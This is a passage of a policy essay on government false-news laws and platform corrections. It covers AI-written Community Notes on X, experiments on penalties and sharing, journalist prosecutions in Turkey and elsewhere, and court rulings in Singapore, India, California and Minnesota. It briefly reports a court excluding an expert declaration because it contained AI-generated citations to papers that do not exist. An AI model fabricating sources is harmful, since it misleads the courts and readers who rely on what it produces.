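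The extra two hours matter because these posts spread widely. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of image posts as in the image sample overall. For AI-generated videos, the same ratio among video posts was 1.25. People mostly liked these posts instead of replying or reposting, so the posts may also have attracted fewer of the quick corrections that appear in replies.

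Chrysidis and colleagues did not compare how notes affect the spread of AI-generated posts with how they affect other posts. The nearest evidence is from Slaughter and colleagues, who found some of the largest reductions in spread when the note's writer objected to altered media. Notes also cut later reposts by 51% for posts with a single image and 46% for posts with a single video, compared with 38% for text. These results are mildly encouraging, but the data are from early 2023, before today's video generators, and "altered media" includes ordinary editing.

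X now automatically attaches a note to other posts that contain the same image. But this would miss a newly generated picture of the same invented event, as would POFMA's identical-copy rule.

### AI that writes the corrections

AI has also made corrections easier to produce. Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, though human volunteers still decide which ones appear. By June 2026, one program run by X's team was writing 52% of all displayed notes, according to the team's paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in about a year.

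Some of that increase might have happened anyway, but AI clearly covers posts that people had left alone. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written notes. The program also submitted the earliest surviving note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers. Quality does not seem to have suffered. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a separate field test on X, raters found 13% of an AI writer's notes helpful and rejected about 1%. Its share of helpful notes was higher than that of 85% of human writers.

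With so many notes available, human ratings have become the main bottleneck. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already accepted. In a replay of past data, this rule would have displayed almost 36,000 extra notes, but the notes X also published would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier.

A government could remove this bottleneck by letting an official approve AI-written corrections without waiting for anyone to agree. This would save many hours but remove the check that makes these notes credible. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and there is no comparable evidence in the POFMA record.

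### Lost sharing of true posts

Most field studies follow only misleading posts, so they can't show whether a correction also discourages people from sharing accurate ones. *Short-term Policies to Fight Disinformation*, by Guriev, Henry and colleagues, reports a Twitter experiment from the 2022 US midterm elections that did measure this. Its 3,501 participants saw two false political tweets and two true ones and could share one of the four on their own accounts.

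Without any intervention, 28% of participants shared a false tweet and 30% shared a true one. Telling participants that a fact-checker had rated the two false tweets, and giving them a link, cut sharing of false tweets by 13.6 percentage points. It also cut sharing of true tweets by 7.8 points, even though nobody had criticised them. A reminder that false news circulates on social media cut sharing of false tweets by 11.5 points and raised sharing of true tweets by 8.1 points.

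By these figures, the reminder did far more for the quality of what people shared, and nobody had to decide which tweets were false. It may work less well if people see it every day, since they get used to repeated messages. The reminder also didn't tell readers which claims were wrong. Knowing that may matter more than what people share when a false health rumour could lead someone to take a dangerous treatment.

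Guriev and colleagues recommend faster fact-checking, even if that means more errors, because fact-checks reduce sharing mainly by reminding people to care about accuracy. That advice would be dangerous for a government to follow. If a notice reduces sharing whether or not it changes anyone's mind, a wrongful notice could suppress accurate criticism about as effectively as a justified one suppresses a lie.

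### Whether corrected authors change

A correction could also make the corrected user more careful in future. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect among 19,854 accounts on X in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. They compared users whose posts received a displayed note with users whose similar posts had proposed notes that never appeared, and followed both groups for four weeks before and after.

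After a first correction, the number of original posts fell by an estimated 0.1%, with a margin of error of less than three percentage points. Later corrections made no clear difference, and the researchers found no overall change in the number of posts that an AI model classified as misleading.

The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material before the correction then posted 10.2% more than expected. Their misleading posts may have risen by 8.3%, though the evidence for that is weaker. These users may have been defiant, or the dispute may have brought them an audience. Chuai and colleagues also cite a field experiment on X in which people who were directly corrected after sharing false political news went on to repost lower-quality, more partisan and more toxic material.

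A note on X does little to its target beyond causing embarrassment. The Online Citizen faced much more serious consequences, but the 25 directions it received did not stop it from publishing claims that ministers judged false. A notice alone is unlikely to change a determined critic's behavior, and any deterrence would have to come from the penalties behind it.

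## Penalties for falsehood: deterrence, prosecutions and self-censorship

A correction notice comes after publication, but a penalty can also affect the decision to publish. People make that decision before they know whether officials will call a statement false, so a penalty can silence those who are right as well as those who are lying. There is little experimental evidence that it mostly silences liars. In Turkey, where spreading false information has been a crime since 2022, several journalists have spent weeks in jail before a court acquitted them or suspended their sentences.

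### Threats and sharing in experiments

Au, Ho and Chiu, in *Stopping Healthcare Misinformation*, asked 363 people in Hong Kong how a law would change what they shared. Each participant read six health articles, three true and three false, judged whether each was true, and rated on a 9-point scale how likely they were to share it. They then answered the sharing question again while imagining a payment of HK$10, a payment of HK$50, and a law that punished people for spreading misinformation whatever their intention.

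The imagined law lowered participants' willingness to share articles they thought were true from 4.67 to 3.95, but raised their willingness to share articles they thought were false from 2.96 to 3.52. Their average willingness across all the articles hardly changed.

Participants judged only 57% of the articles correctly, so their beliefs were a poor guide to the truth. If their willingness to share an article depended only on whether they believed it, these figures imply that the law lowered willingness to share from 3.81 to 3.74 for true articles and raised it from 3.58 to 3.68 for false ones. The gap in favor of true articles would then have shrunk from 0.23 points to 0.06.

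The drop for believed articles makes sense because the law ignored intention and participants were right only 58% of the time when they called an article true, so sharing one carried a real risk. The rise for disbelieved articles is harder to explain, since a threat of punishment shouldn't make people more willing to share something they think is false. If participants answered in the order the paper lists, the question about the law came just after offers of money, which had raised willingness to share disbelieved articles to 4.17. Some people may have adjusted down from that number instead of starting afresh. The same adjustment would have made the drop for believed articles look smaller than it was, so the evidence that the law discourages sharing true content is the more reliable part of the result, although participants were responding to a hypothetical law.

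Alizadeh, Hoes and Gilardi (2023) tested penalties alongside rewards in *Tokenization of social media engagements*, a survey experiment on plans to pay social media users for engagement. Hypothetical rewards made people more willing to share both false news and other news. Penalties for objectionable content reduced this increase but did not eliminate it. Such penalties would hardly affect someone who runs anonymous AI-generated video channels for advertising money, though the rewards would still apply in full.

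Public correction by other users can also punish a person who shares a falsehood. In *Nudging punishment against sharing of fake news* (Meiske, Andrighetto and Polizzi di Sorrentino, 2024), participants joined discussions that resembled an online forum. Those who saw earlier users correct a fake news post were more likely to write a correction themselves and to think it socially appropriate. This held even after the researchers controlled for how accurate participants thought the post was. This is a little worrying, because it suggests that people might also join in correcting a true post if the first reply wrongly called it false. The experiment involved no legal threat and doesn't show whether the people who were corrected became more careful.

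### Counting laws and prisoners

Lim and Bradshaw (2023), in *Chilling Legislation*, found that 78 countries adopted 105 laws against false or misleading information between 2011 and 2022. They searched databases, news articles, reports and legislative proposals for terms such as "fake news" and "disinformation". Governments passed 14 of the laws in the first five years and 91 in the next seven, including 36 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The total includes laws that promote media literacy or make platforms more transparent, as well as laws in 31 countries that order people to remove content or publish corrections.

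The Center for News, Technology & Innovation's *Most “Fake News” Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good* (2024) examines the wording of 32 laws and bills from 31 countries, dating from 2020 to 2023. Only seven define false news. Fourteen clearly let a government body decide what is false, and most of the others are unclear on this point. Twenty allow prison sentences, from less than a month in Lesotho to 20 years in Zimbabwe. Because the review includes bills and does not track enforcement, it shows what officials could do but does not distinguish harsh laws that are never used from those that send many people to prison.

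Counts of jailed journalists give some indication of how often governments use penalties for false news. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* lists 330 journalists in jail for their work on 1 December 2025. Of these, 61% faced "anti-state" charges such as terrorism. The report describes three people in Venezuela held on false-news accusations but gives no worldwide total for such charges. In 2022, the committee counted 39 journalists jailed on false-news charges, out of 363 in jail, according to the Center for News, Technology & Innovation.

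A count taken on one day each December misses journalists who are jailed and released between counts. To fill this gap, the Committee to Protect Journalists now also runs a database of journalists held for more than 48 hours, starting from December 2024 (*Journalist jailings imperil a free press worldwide*, 2026). Adding the yearly counts together creates another problem, because a reporter held for three Decembers is counted three times. Lim and Bradshaw report 22 journalists jailed on charges of spreading false information from 2011 to 2015 and 225 from 2016 to 2022, and these totals seem to be sums of this kind.

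The two trends do not by themselves show that the new laws put the journalists in jail. One government can account for most of the world total. In 2018, Egypt held 19 of the 28 journalists jailed on false-news charges. Governments can also change the charges they use without jailing more people. If a country jails 20 journalists a year, and a new false-news law raises the number charged with false news from four to 12, the false-news count triples while the number of prisoners stays the same. Iran needed no new law, because prosecutors there already used old defamation laws and secret courts. Governments that want to jail reporters are also more likely to pass false-news laws.

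The counts can also understate repression, because most leave out people who aren't journalists. Lim and Bradshaw cite an analysis that found more than 300 arrests for spreading misinformation about COVID-19, many of ordinary citizens. In July 2025 a Tunisian court sentenced Ramla Dahmani in her absence to two years in prison on false-news charges. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *false news* page, she had been campaigning for her jailed sister, a political commentator.

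### Turkey's disinformation offence

In October 2022 Turkey made publicly spreading misleading information a crime punishable by one to three years in prison, under Article 217/A of its penal code. The article applies only if the speaker intends to cause anxiety, fear or panic and the information is capable of disturbing public peace. Feti Yıldız, a senior lawmaker who helped bring in the law, said in February 2026 that it "has no issue with news or journalists".

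The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s disinformation law used to charge at least 83 journalists since 2022* reports figures to April 2026 from the data project Veriler Ne Diyor? They show 83 journalists charged 114 times, through 54 investigations, 39 court cases, 11 detentions and 10 arrests. The 114 is the sum of those four categories, so it may count several stages of the same case, and the figure of 83 people is safer to use.

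Prosecutors took no further action in 41 of the 54 investigations. Courts had by then sentenced three journalists to prison, and a higher court had overturned at least one of those sentences. The low conviction rate may mean that officials open weak cases because a case can deter reporting even without a conviction. The events of autumn 2026 fit this explanation better than the possibility that Turkish courts protect the press.

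İsmail Arı, a reporter for the newspaper BirGün, reposted a message in which Ebubekir Şahin, the former head of Turkey's broadcasting regulator, mentioned attending an event with a man named in a funding investigation. Arı was jailed after Şahin complained. "The source is Ebubekir Şahin," he told the court, "and the prosecution is labelling my source as unreliable." At the first hearing, on 19 November, the prosecutor asked for an acquittal and the court agreed (Taşkıran, 2026, *Court rules for acquittal and release of İsmail Arı*). Arı had spent 30 days in custody. He had already spent more than two months in jail earlier that year, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Turkey / Europe & Central Asia* page.

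İrem Delice, an editor at a local paper, announced the death of a woman called Gülşen Erdoğan under the headline "Erdoğan has died". She spent 76 days in jail before her first hearing, on 12 November, according to Bianet's *Cumhurbaşkanıyla aynı soyadı taşıyan kişinin ölüm haberine 1 yıl hapis cezası* (2026). Bianet reports a one-year sentence, while the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish courts give 2 journalists suspended sentences* (2026) reports a suspended sentence of 15 months. The headline was literally true but obviously misleading, and adding the dead woman's first name would have fixed it.

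Fırat Fıstık was sentenced to 15 months on the same day over a story that a ministry was buying goods from Israel (Bianet's *'Dezenformasyon' suçlamasıyla bir ceza da Fırat Fıstık’a* (2026)). On 27 November, a court acquitted Mustafa Balcı and sentenced Şaban Sevinç to 15 months, but released both after 49 days in prison (Bianet's *Journalists Şaban Sevinç, Mustafa Balcı released after 49 days in prison* (2026)). Together Arı, Delice, Balcı and Sevinç spent 204 days in jail that autumn. All four seem to have been free by 1 December, so a census on that date would not count them. Between the two most recent censuses, the number of journalists in Turkish jails fell from 11 to eight.

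Jail before trial especially affects whether honest reporters publish. Suppose a reporter is 90% sure of a story and values publishing it at 10 points. She would lose 100 points if convicted, and courts convict half of the people who publish false stories and nobody who publishes a true one. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5 points, so she publishes. Now suppose police also jail half of the reporters who annoy officials, whether or not their stories are true, and each jailed reporter loses 20 points. Her expected loss rises by 10 points to 15, and she drops the story. Checking her facts more carefully wouldn't make publishing worthwhile, because even if she were 100% sure, her expected loss would be 10 points, as much as she values the story.

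Some of the prosecuted reporting was accurate. Between February 2023 and January 2024, Turkish officials charged at least 14 journalists over their coverage of that February's earthquakes. One had reported unrest in a prison, which official correspondence confirmed during the trial. Correcting a mistake also offers little protection. Police detained Mehmet Yetim, editor-in-chief of the local broadcaster Kulis TV, in April 2026 even though he had already corrected the error in his report, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Journalist Mehmet Yetim arrested in Turkey for ‘spreading disinformation’* (2026).

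IPI's *Turkey* (2026), a joint statement by press freedom groups, calls for the repeal of Article 217/A. Repeal would remove one of many legal grounds for prosecuting journalists. The Turkish Journalists' Union counted more than 300 journalists facing prosecution between April 2025 and April 2026, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Over 300 journalists prosecuted in Turkey*. That is several times the number charged under Article 217/A in its first three and a half years, so the union's figure almost certainly includes other offences.

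### Malaysia, China and South Korea

Malaysia's parliament passed the Anti-Fake News Act, which has since been repealed, in April 2018, a month before a general election. The maximum penalty was six years in prison and a fine of RM500,000. The first person convicted was Salah Salem Saleh Sulaiman, a Danish visitor who had posted a video accusing police of taking 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. Police said they had arrived in eight minutes. He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to a week in prison and a fine of RM10,000. His claim was apparently false, but it was also a complaint about a public service, and publishing the call log would have answered it.

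The opposition won the election. According to Lim and Bradshaw, opposition politicians, independent media and rights groups had presented the Act as a cover for government corruption, and this did more to defeat it than talk of civil liberties alone. The new government's first attempt at repeal failed in the upper house, but its second succeeded in December 2019. Prosecutions for false information continued under older laws. The news site Malaysiakini also had to pay a RM500,000 fine over reader comments on an article, and raised the money from supporters. If repeal changed so little, the law may not have been the main cause of the repression. Its opponents were still right to seek repeal, since older offences often carry lower penalties or are harder to prove.

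On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about an outbreak that looked like SARS, and screenshots soon spread. Officials reprimanded him, without a trial, for "spreading rumors". Big Think recounts that on 3 January he signed a police document stating that his comments "were not factual and broke the law". He died of COVID-19 in early February, and the Chinese government later declared him a martyr.

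Li's warning was partly wrong, because he named SARS and the disease turned out to come from a new but related virus. An official could have justified a correction under a test like POFMA's, which treats a statement as false if any part of it is false. A good correction would have said that the virus was not SARS but that doctors should still protect themselves. Li was instead reprimanded and told to stop talking about a real danger. The reprimand was mild compared with being jailed in Turkey, but the harm from silencing someone depends on what they would have said next and on how many colleagues keep quiet as a result, and nobody can count the doctors in Wuhan who noticed something that week and said nothing.

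South Korea chose financial penalties over prison in an amendment that its National Assembly passed in December 2025 and that is due to take effect in July 2026. The amendment, which is separate from the country's election deepfake ban, lets courts order news organisations and large online channels to pay up to five times a victim's proven losses if they spread false or manipulated information to cause harm or make a profit. The media regulator can fine repeat offenders up to 1 billion won once courts have found the information false.

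Leaving the question of truth to a court is a safeguard, and the requirement of a bad motive should protect honest mistakes. But multiplied damages make a lawsuit more frightening. If an editor thinks there is a 5% chance of losing a case over losses of 100 million won, the expected damages rise from 5 million to 25 million won, before legal fees. A large company or a politician can bring such a case against a small outlet without expecting to win. Five months is too short a period to show how often that happens, since few cases would have reached a final judgment.

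### Officials who call real footage AI-made

AI gives officials a new way to deny real events, whether by mistake or deliberately. In September 2025, US President Donald Trump said that a video of someone throwing objects from an upper window of the White House was probably AI-generated. A White House official had already told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might blame AI. The same week, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that footage of an American strike on a boat was AI-made, although the strike had taken place.

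Neither man ordered anyone to label the footage false, and journalists could contradict both of them without legal risk. Two incidents cannot establish how common such claims are, but they show that officials make them even when their own staff or another government can easily expose them. The experiments on the liar's dividend suggest that these claims mostly fail when people can watch the video.

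The danger is greater where officials can prosecute. Under an offence like Turkey's, a prosecutor could charge someone who posted genuine footage of police violence with spreading a deepfake. The defendant would have to show that the recording was real, perhaps from a cell and perhaps without the original file, since police often seize it with the phone. By the time of an acquittal months later, the footage would no longer matter. Requiring officials to produce the forensic evidence before any arrest would remove much of this risk, and would be a small burden on them when a clip really is fake.

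### What journalists leave out

Most evidence on self-censorship comes from asking people about it. Between July 2020 and August 2022, researchers interviewed ten people in Singapore and ten in Indonesia, mostly journalists and editors. Nineteen of the 20 said that officials had at some point used false-news laws to attack or discredit independent media, politicians or activists. The exception was an Indonesian news director and former politician who had helped introduce his country's law. The researchers found some participants through others, so the sample is a well-informed circle and can't be used to estimate what share of all journalists self-censor.

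The interviews are more useful for understanding how self-censorship works. PJ Thum, who ran the independent Singaporean site New Naratif, said the government could block the site, take him to court or pursue the organisation for up to half a million dollars. "These are the things hanging over our heads", he said. The journalist Kirsten Han said she covered sensitive subjects such as the death penalty for foreign publications to keep her reporting out of the government's control. Readers in Singapore might still find those articles, but an outlet without foreign contacts can't publish abroad this way.

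Sources, like reporters, can censor themselves. An investigative editor in Indonesia said that victims of sexual abuse usually avoid the press because they fear the country's electronic information law, which allows prison sentences of up to six years. After police labeled one of the editor's stories a hoax, a separate police source refused to talk.

Han also described a benefit of the fear of a POFMA order, which she said "pushes you to find more evidence to support the story". An Indonesian editor said much the same about her country's law. Supporters of penalties hope for this effect, and it probably does improve some reporting. But finding more evidence takes time and money, and sometimes the government holds it. Han pointed out that Singapore has no freedom of information law, so a reporter may be unable to check a claim that a minister can quickly refute.

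Several Singaporean journalists said that self-censorship was common before POFMA because of licensing rules and the Sedition Act, which Singapore has since repealed. This makes it harder to measure a law's effect by comparing what people published before and after it. If editors were already avoiding a subject, their output might barely change when the law took effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they were not censoring themselves.

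A good comparison would also need a similar country without a new law. Suppose articles criticising the government fell from 100 a month to 70 after a law passed in 2020, and from 100 to 85 in a neighbouring country that passed none. The pandemic may explain the neighbour's decline, which leaves a further fall of 15 articles a month that the law might have caused. An independent reviewer would then have to check a sample of articles from before the law. If four in five were accurate, the law probably removed about 12 accurate articles and three inaccurate ones each month, assuming it discouraged both kinds equally. The counts of laws and prisoners are not enough for this calculation, and Lim and Bradshaw acknowledge that the silencing effect is hard to measure.

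### Corrections as the milder choice

Falsehoods that lead to violence give supporters of these laws a strong argument. After a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, posts gave a false name for the attacker and called him a Muslim asylum seeker. Police said the name was wrong, but rioters attacked a mosque and hotels housing asylum seekers. A defamation suit would have been useless, since the named man did not exist and a court would have needed months. Punishing people who knowingly invent a claim to start trouble is reasonable in such cases, and a narrow offence can do that. Denmark's 2019 law, for example, has a maximum sentence of 12 years but applies only to disinformation that helps a foreign state influence public opinion.

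Most of the cases above are very different from Southport, as they concern a misleading headline, a reposted message, a complaint about the police and a doctor's warning. In such cases, supporters of correction laws can fairly reply that a correction notice is much milder than a prosecution. If Turkey's government had ordered Delice to add a first name to her headline, readers would have learned the truth and she would not have spent 76 days in jail.

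Singapore's record partly supports this. Officials have issued 190 correction orders under POFMA and charged two people, one of them Kokila Annamalai. Even if every order went to a different person, about one recipient in a hundred would have been charged. None of the POFMA cases described so far involved Turkish-style detention, with weeks in jail before a first hearing.

People interviewed in Singapore and Indonesia described much the same caution among journalists, even though Indonesia has jailed journalists and editors under its law and Singapore has mostly issued notices. A correction order may be enough to make journalists cautious, because it can bring legal costs, force the publisher to buy a newspaper advertisement, or label them liars. Journalists may also be responding to the prison term behind the order, however seldom prosecutors ask for it. Singapore's older restrictions on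 the press may also contribute. Interviews from only two countries aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The second explanation would be the easiest to act on, because platforms can deliver a correction without the speaker's help, as in Annamalai's case. A law that relied on platforms and dropped the criminal penalty for speakers who refuse would deter liars less. But it would let speakers stand by true statements without risking prison, while readers saw both the statement and the correction.

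## Court rulings on officials deciding what is false

Singapore's highest court has upheld ministers' power to order corrections. Judges in India struck down a government fact-checking unit before it could begin work under a new rule. A federal judge in California struck down two laws on election deepfakes, and a Paris court refused the first request under France's law on false election claims. The courts applied different constitutions, but all had to consider who may decide that a statement is false, and on what evidence.

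### What a disputed sentence means

In June 2019 the Singapore Democratic Party (SDP), an opposition party, published an article about foreign workers that mentioned "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs [professionals, managers, executives and technicians] getting retrenched". In December the Minister for Manpower ordered corrections to the article and to two Facebook posts that linked to it, saying there was no rising trend of local PMET retrenchment.

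Whether the sentence was false depends on what it meant. Suppose firms lay off 1,000 local workers one year, 600 of them PMETs, and 800 the next year, 560 of them PMETs. The PMETs' share of layoffs rises from 60% to 70%, although fewer PMETs lose their jobs. The SDP said it had meant this kind of share and had relied on a newspaper article headlined "PMETs make up rising share of retrenched locals".

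The High Court rejected that reading. It also rejected the government's main reading, that the number of layoffs was rising, because the SDP had written "proportion". It upheld the corrections on a third reading, that a growing proportion of all local PMETs were losing their jobs. In *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld them on the government's main reading, reasoning that ordinary readers would think the number of layoffs was rising.

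Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*, a summary by a law student, sets out the test that judges now use. Judges first determine what the minister meant by the statement in the order, and then whether the post contains that statement. They then ask whether the statement is one of fact, is false, and was communicated in Singapore.

The second step gives ministers the most discretion. A court in a libel case often has to settle on a single meaning, but the Court of Appeal refused to apply that rule to POFMA because Parliament wanted officials to act quickly. A false reading is sufficient at this step if an appreciable segment of the audience would reasonably read the post that way. The author's intention is irrelevant, and a post can receive a correction even if it also has a true reading.

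Under the test, a reading that only an insignificant group would adopt doesn't count, and a court can't uphold a correction by finding some other falsehood in the post. These limits gave the SDP a partial victory. One of its Facebook posts had a graphic showing a fall in "local" PMET employment, and the minister took "local" to include permanent residents. The court held that readers would think only of citizens, because the post used the phrase "home-grown Singaporean talent", and it set aside half of one of the three directions.

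Jom, an online magazine, lost two appeals in 2023 over articles about ministers and their rented bungalows. One article discussed why Instagram had blocked access in Singapore to a post about the son of K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister. Jom wrote, "We don't know if this request came from Shanmugam," and reported Meta's explanation that a court order required the block. In *The Inquiry Pte Ltd v Attorney-General and another matter* (2023), the Singapore High Court held that the article still asserted, "by a series of speculative associations", that the government had caused the block.

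Jom had added notes to its articles denying that it had made the statements in question. The judge held that a denial added after an order was not grounds for setting the order aside, and that in any case Jom's bare denials did little to change the impression the articles gave. She accepted that a passage about renovation costs could have several meanings, including Jom's, but upheld that correction too.

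This approach makes sense because a writer can mislead people by insinuation without stating a falsehood. But it makes court results a poor measure of wrongful corrections, because the claim the author meant to make may still be true when a judge dismisses an appeal.

### Who has to prove it, and how long it takes

Two High Court judges had disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. One placed it on the minister, partly because a ministry usually has far more information than its critic. The Court of Appeal placed it on the recipient of the correction order, reasoning that the law presumes officials act lawfully and that critics could otherwise force ministers to answer frivolous challenges.

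To meet the burden, the recipient needs only enough material to raise a reasonable suspicion that the order was wrong, and the minister must then answer it. The court decides the facts for itself, on the balance of probabilities. It also rejected the Attorney-General's argument that a statement could lose constitutional protection before any court had found it false, a position the chief justice called "untenable", according to Mothership (2021).

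Even a light burden can be hard to meet when the government holds all the evidence. The Online Citizen's appeal concerned an article that reported a Malaysian group's claim that Singapore's prison officers kicked prisoners' necks when the rope broke during a hanging. The group cited an unnamed former officer. The minister relied on his officials' knowledge that no such practice existed. The site offered no evidence that the claim was true. It argued that it had only reported what the group said, but the court held that neutral reporting was no defence.

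The site made no attempt to prove the claim, so it probably could not have won. But an outsider would have struggled to prove such a claim even if it were true, and an officer who came forward might risk prosecution for revealing official secrets. Losing a case like this is therefore weaker evidence that a claim is false than losing one about published employment statistics.

The first stage of review can be fast. The SDP received a ruling 28 days after filing its case on 8 January 2020, and Jom received one 52 days after receiving its directions. But the Court of Appeal did not decide the SDP's case until October 2021, almost 22 months after the original orders.

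Another challenge by the party was slow even at the first stage. Officials issued the direction on 4 July 2020, six days before a general election, and the Singapore High Court ruled on it in May 2022 in *Singapore Democratic Party v Attorney-General* (2022). The party lost, and the Court of Appeal refused permission for a further appeal (Legal Wires). If the High Court had found the direction wrong, voters would have learned this nearly two years after the election.

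Few challenges succeed in any case. The SDP's partial victory was the only success among the eight appeals brought by June 2024.

### Whether a correction notice is compelled speech

The Online Citizen also argued that a correction direction forces a publisher to defame itself by announcing that it has published a falsehood. The Court of Appeal replied that the original stays up and that the publisher can say, just as visibly, that it disputes the order, which implies that a notice does not restrict speech.

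The court discussed *Wooley v. Maynard*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court let New Hampshire drivers cover the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their licence plates. The Singaporean judges preferred the dissent, which argued that a driver who disliked the motto could disown it with a bumper sticker. That argument is fairly persuasive for a notice on a website, where a reply is free, but less so for the newspaper notice that The Online Citizen had to buy in 2026, since an equally visible reply would have meant buying a second advertisement.

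The Court of Appeal added that the Act would be constitutional even if notices did restrict speech. Singapore's constitution allows limits on speech in the interest of public order, and the judges held that this ground covers falsehoods that undermine trust in public institutions or influence elections. The SDP objected that governments have no monopoly on knowledge and good sense. The court answered that nobody may use lies to undermine an elected government, whatever its merits. That answer depends on the claim being a lie, which is what the two sides dispute when the government issues a direction.

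### India's government fact-check unit

India's central government amended its internet rules in April 2023 to let a government unit identify "fake, false or misleading" content about the government's business. Platforms that kept such content online risked losing their legal immunity for what users post. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations challenged the rule. According to Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024), the unit would probably have consisted entirely of government appointees.

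The rule was barely in operation. The government promised the Bombay High Court not to set up the unit during the case, and it extended that promise 11 times (Supreme Court of India, 2024). On 31 January 2024 the two High Court judges disagreed about whether the rule was constitutional, and the case went to a third. The government announced the unit on 20 March, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day (JURIST, *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns*, 2024).

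The third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with the challengers that September, and the High Court struck down the rule on the 26th. He found that the rule violated the constitutional rights to equality, free speech and the practice of a profession, and that it went beyond the law under which ministers had made it (Fox Mandal's *Centre’s Fact Check Unit Unconstitutional*). He also found "fake, false and misleading" too vague, NDTV reports. Another problem was that the government would have been judging claims about itself.

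Justice Neela Gokhale, who had voted to uphold the rule in January, thought that the government was best placed to know the facts about its own work and that its appointees were not biased merely because it had chosen them. Singapore's Court of Appeal similarly presumed that officials act lawfully. Gokhale was right that a ministry often knows the facts best, but its officials also know which facts would embarrass it. The Indian rule also offered no appeal comparable to Singapore's.

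The ruling removed only the government's power to make platforms act when officials judged a claim about the government's own business to be false. It did not prevent the government from answering false claims on its own accounts or requiring labels on AI-made content.

### Satire and California's deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan", posted a parody campaign advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal and signed two bills on 17 September. Kohls sued the same day.

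One of the laws, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" election content with malice in the 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days afterwards (Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*). Anyone who saw the content could sue. Satire was lawful only if it was labeled as manipulated, in letters at least as large as any other text in the video.

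In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law on 2 October 2024. Judge John Mendez noted that the required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. A satirist would therefore have had to choose between ruining the joke and risking a lawsuit from any viewer who objected. The EU's lighter disclosure rule for satire avoids most of this problem.

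Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to have a compelling reason for restricting speech and to use the least restrictive means available. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling reason. But he thought that counter-speech, in which people answer a false video with facts, was less restrictive than a ban, and that victims could already sue for defamation. His preference for counter-speech follows the precedent of *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court protected a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor, partly because other people could easily expose the lie.

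In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839 in full. *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025), from the conservative site Legal Insurrection, reports that he found the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. For example, it covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's chances but not flattering ones. Mendez also found its definition of electoral harm too vague, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page from Kohls's lawyers at HLLI. His order stops the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs.

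The second law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Kohls, Elon Musk's company X and others challenged it, and Mendez struck it down the same month. He based that decision on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, and not on free speech. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026. If the appeals judges agree with Mendez about Section 230, they won't need to decide whether the US Constitution lets a state order platforms to remove deepfakes.

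### The states' case for regulation

California argued that AB 2839 passed strict scrutiny, that the label gave satirists a safe way to publish, and that the law was clear enough to follow. The campaign group EPIC supported the state in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025).

There is also good evidence that counter-speech is an incomplete remedy. In one of the deepfake experiments described earlier, a warning removed only part of a fake confession's influence on viewers. A city council candidate is far less likely than a presidential candidate to reach voters with a reply, and a fake released the night before an election leaves almost no time for one. But a compelled label is also a kind of warning, so the experiment gives little reason to expect labels to work much better. It better supports a narrow ban on realistic fakes in the last days of a campaign.

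Minnesota defended its law with an expert declaration on the dangers of deepfakes by the Stanford researcher Jeff Hancock. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration in January 2025 because it contained AI-generated citations to two academic papers that did not exist.

Minnesota's law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election or party convention if the person knows that it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate's reputation or influence the result (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused on procedural grounds to suspend the law, because Mary Franson, a state politician who had sued alongside Kohls, had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)).

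Kohls had lacked standing to sue because Minnesota's law covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and Provinzino found that Kohls's videos, which he labels as parody, fell outside it. This narrow definition protected his satire, but it also prevented him from testing whether the law was constitutional.

In X's challenge to Minnesota's ban, Provinzino ruled in December 2025 that the company had no standing to bring its Section 230 claim, while its free-speech claim remained on hold (FindLaw). None of these decisions established that the ban complies with the First Amendment.

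In July 2026, the Delhi High Court also considered AI satire, in a case brought by the Indian politician Raghav Chadha. It held that public figures must accept satire as an unpleasant part of the job, but did not rule out court action against malicious or vulgar AI content that seriously damages a person's dignity, according to SCC Online's *Political Satire, a Dog Dressed as Lord Krishna, and 40+ More Stories* (2026).

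### France's 48-hour judge

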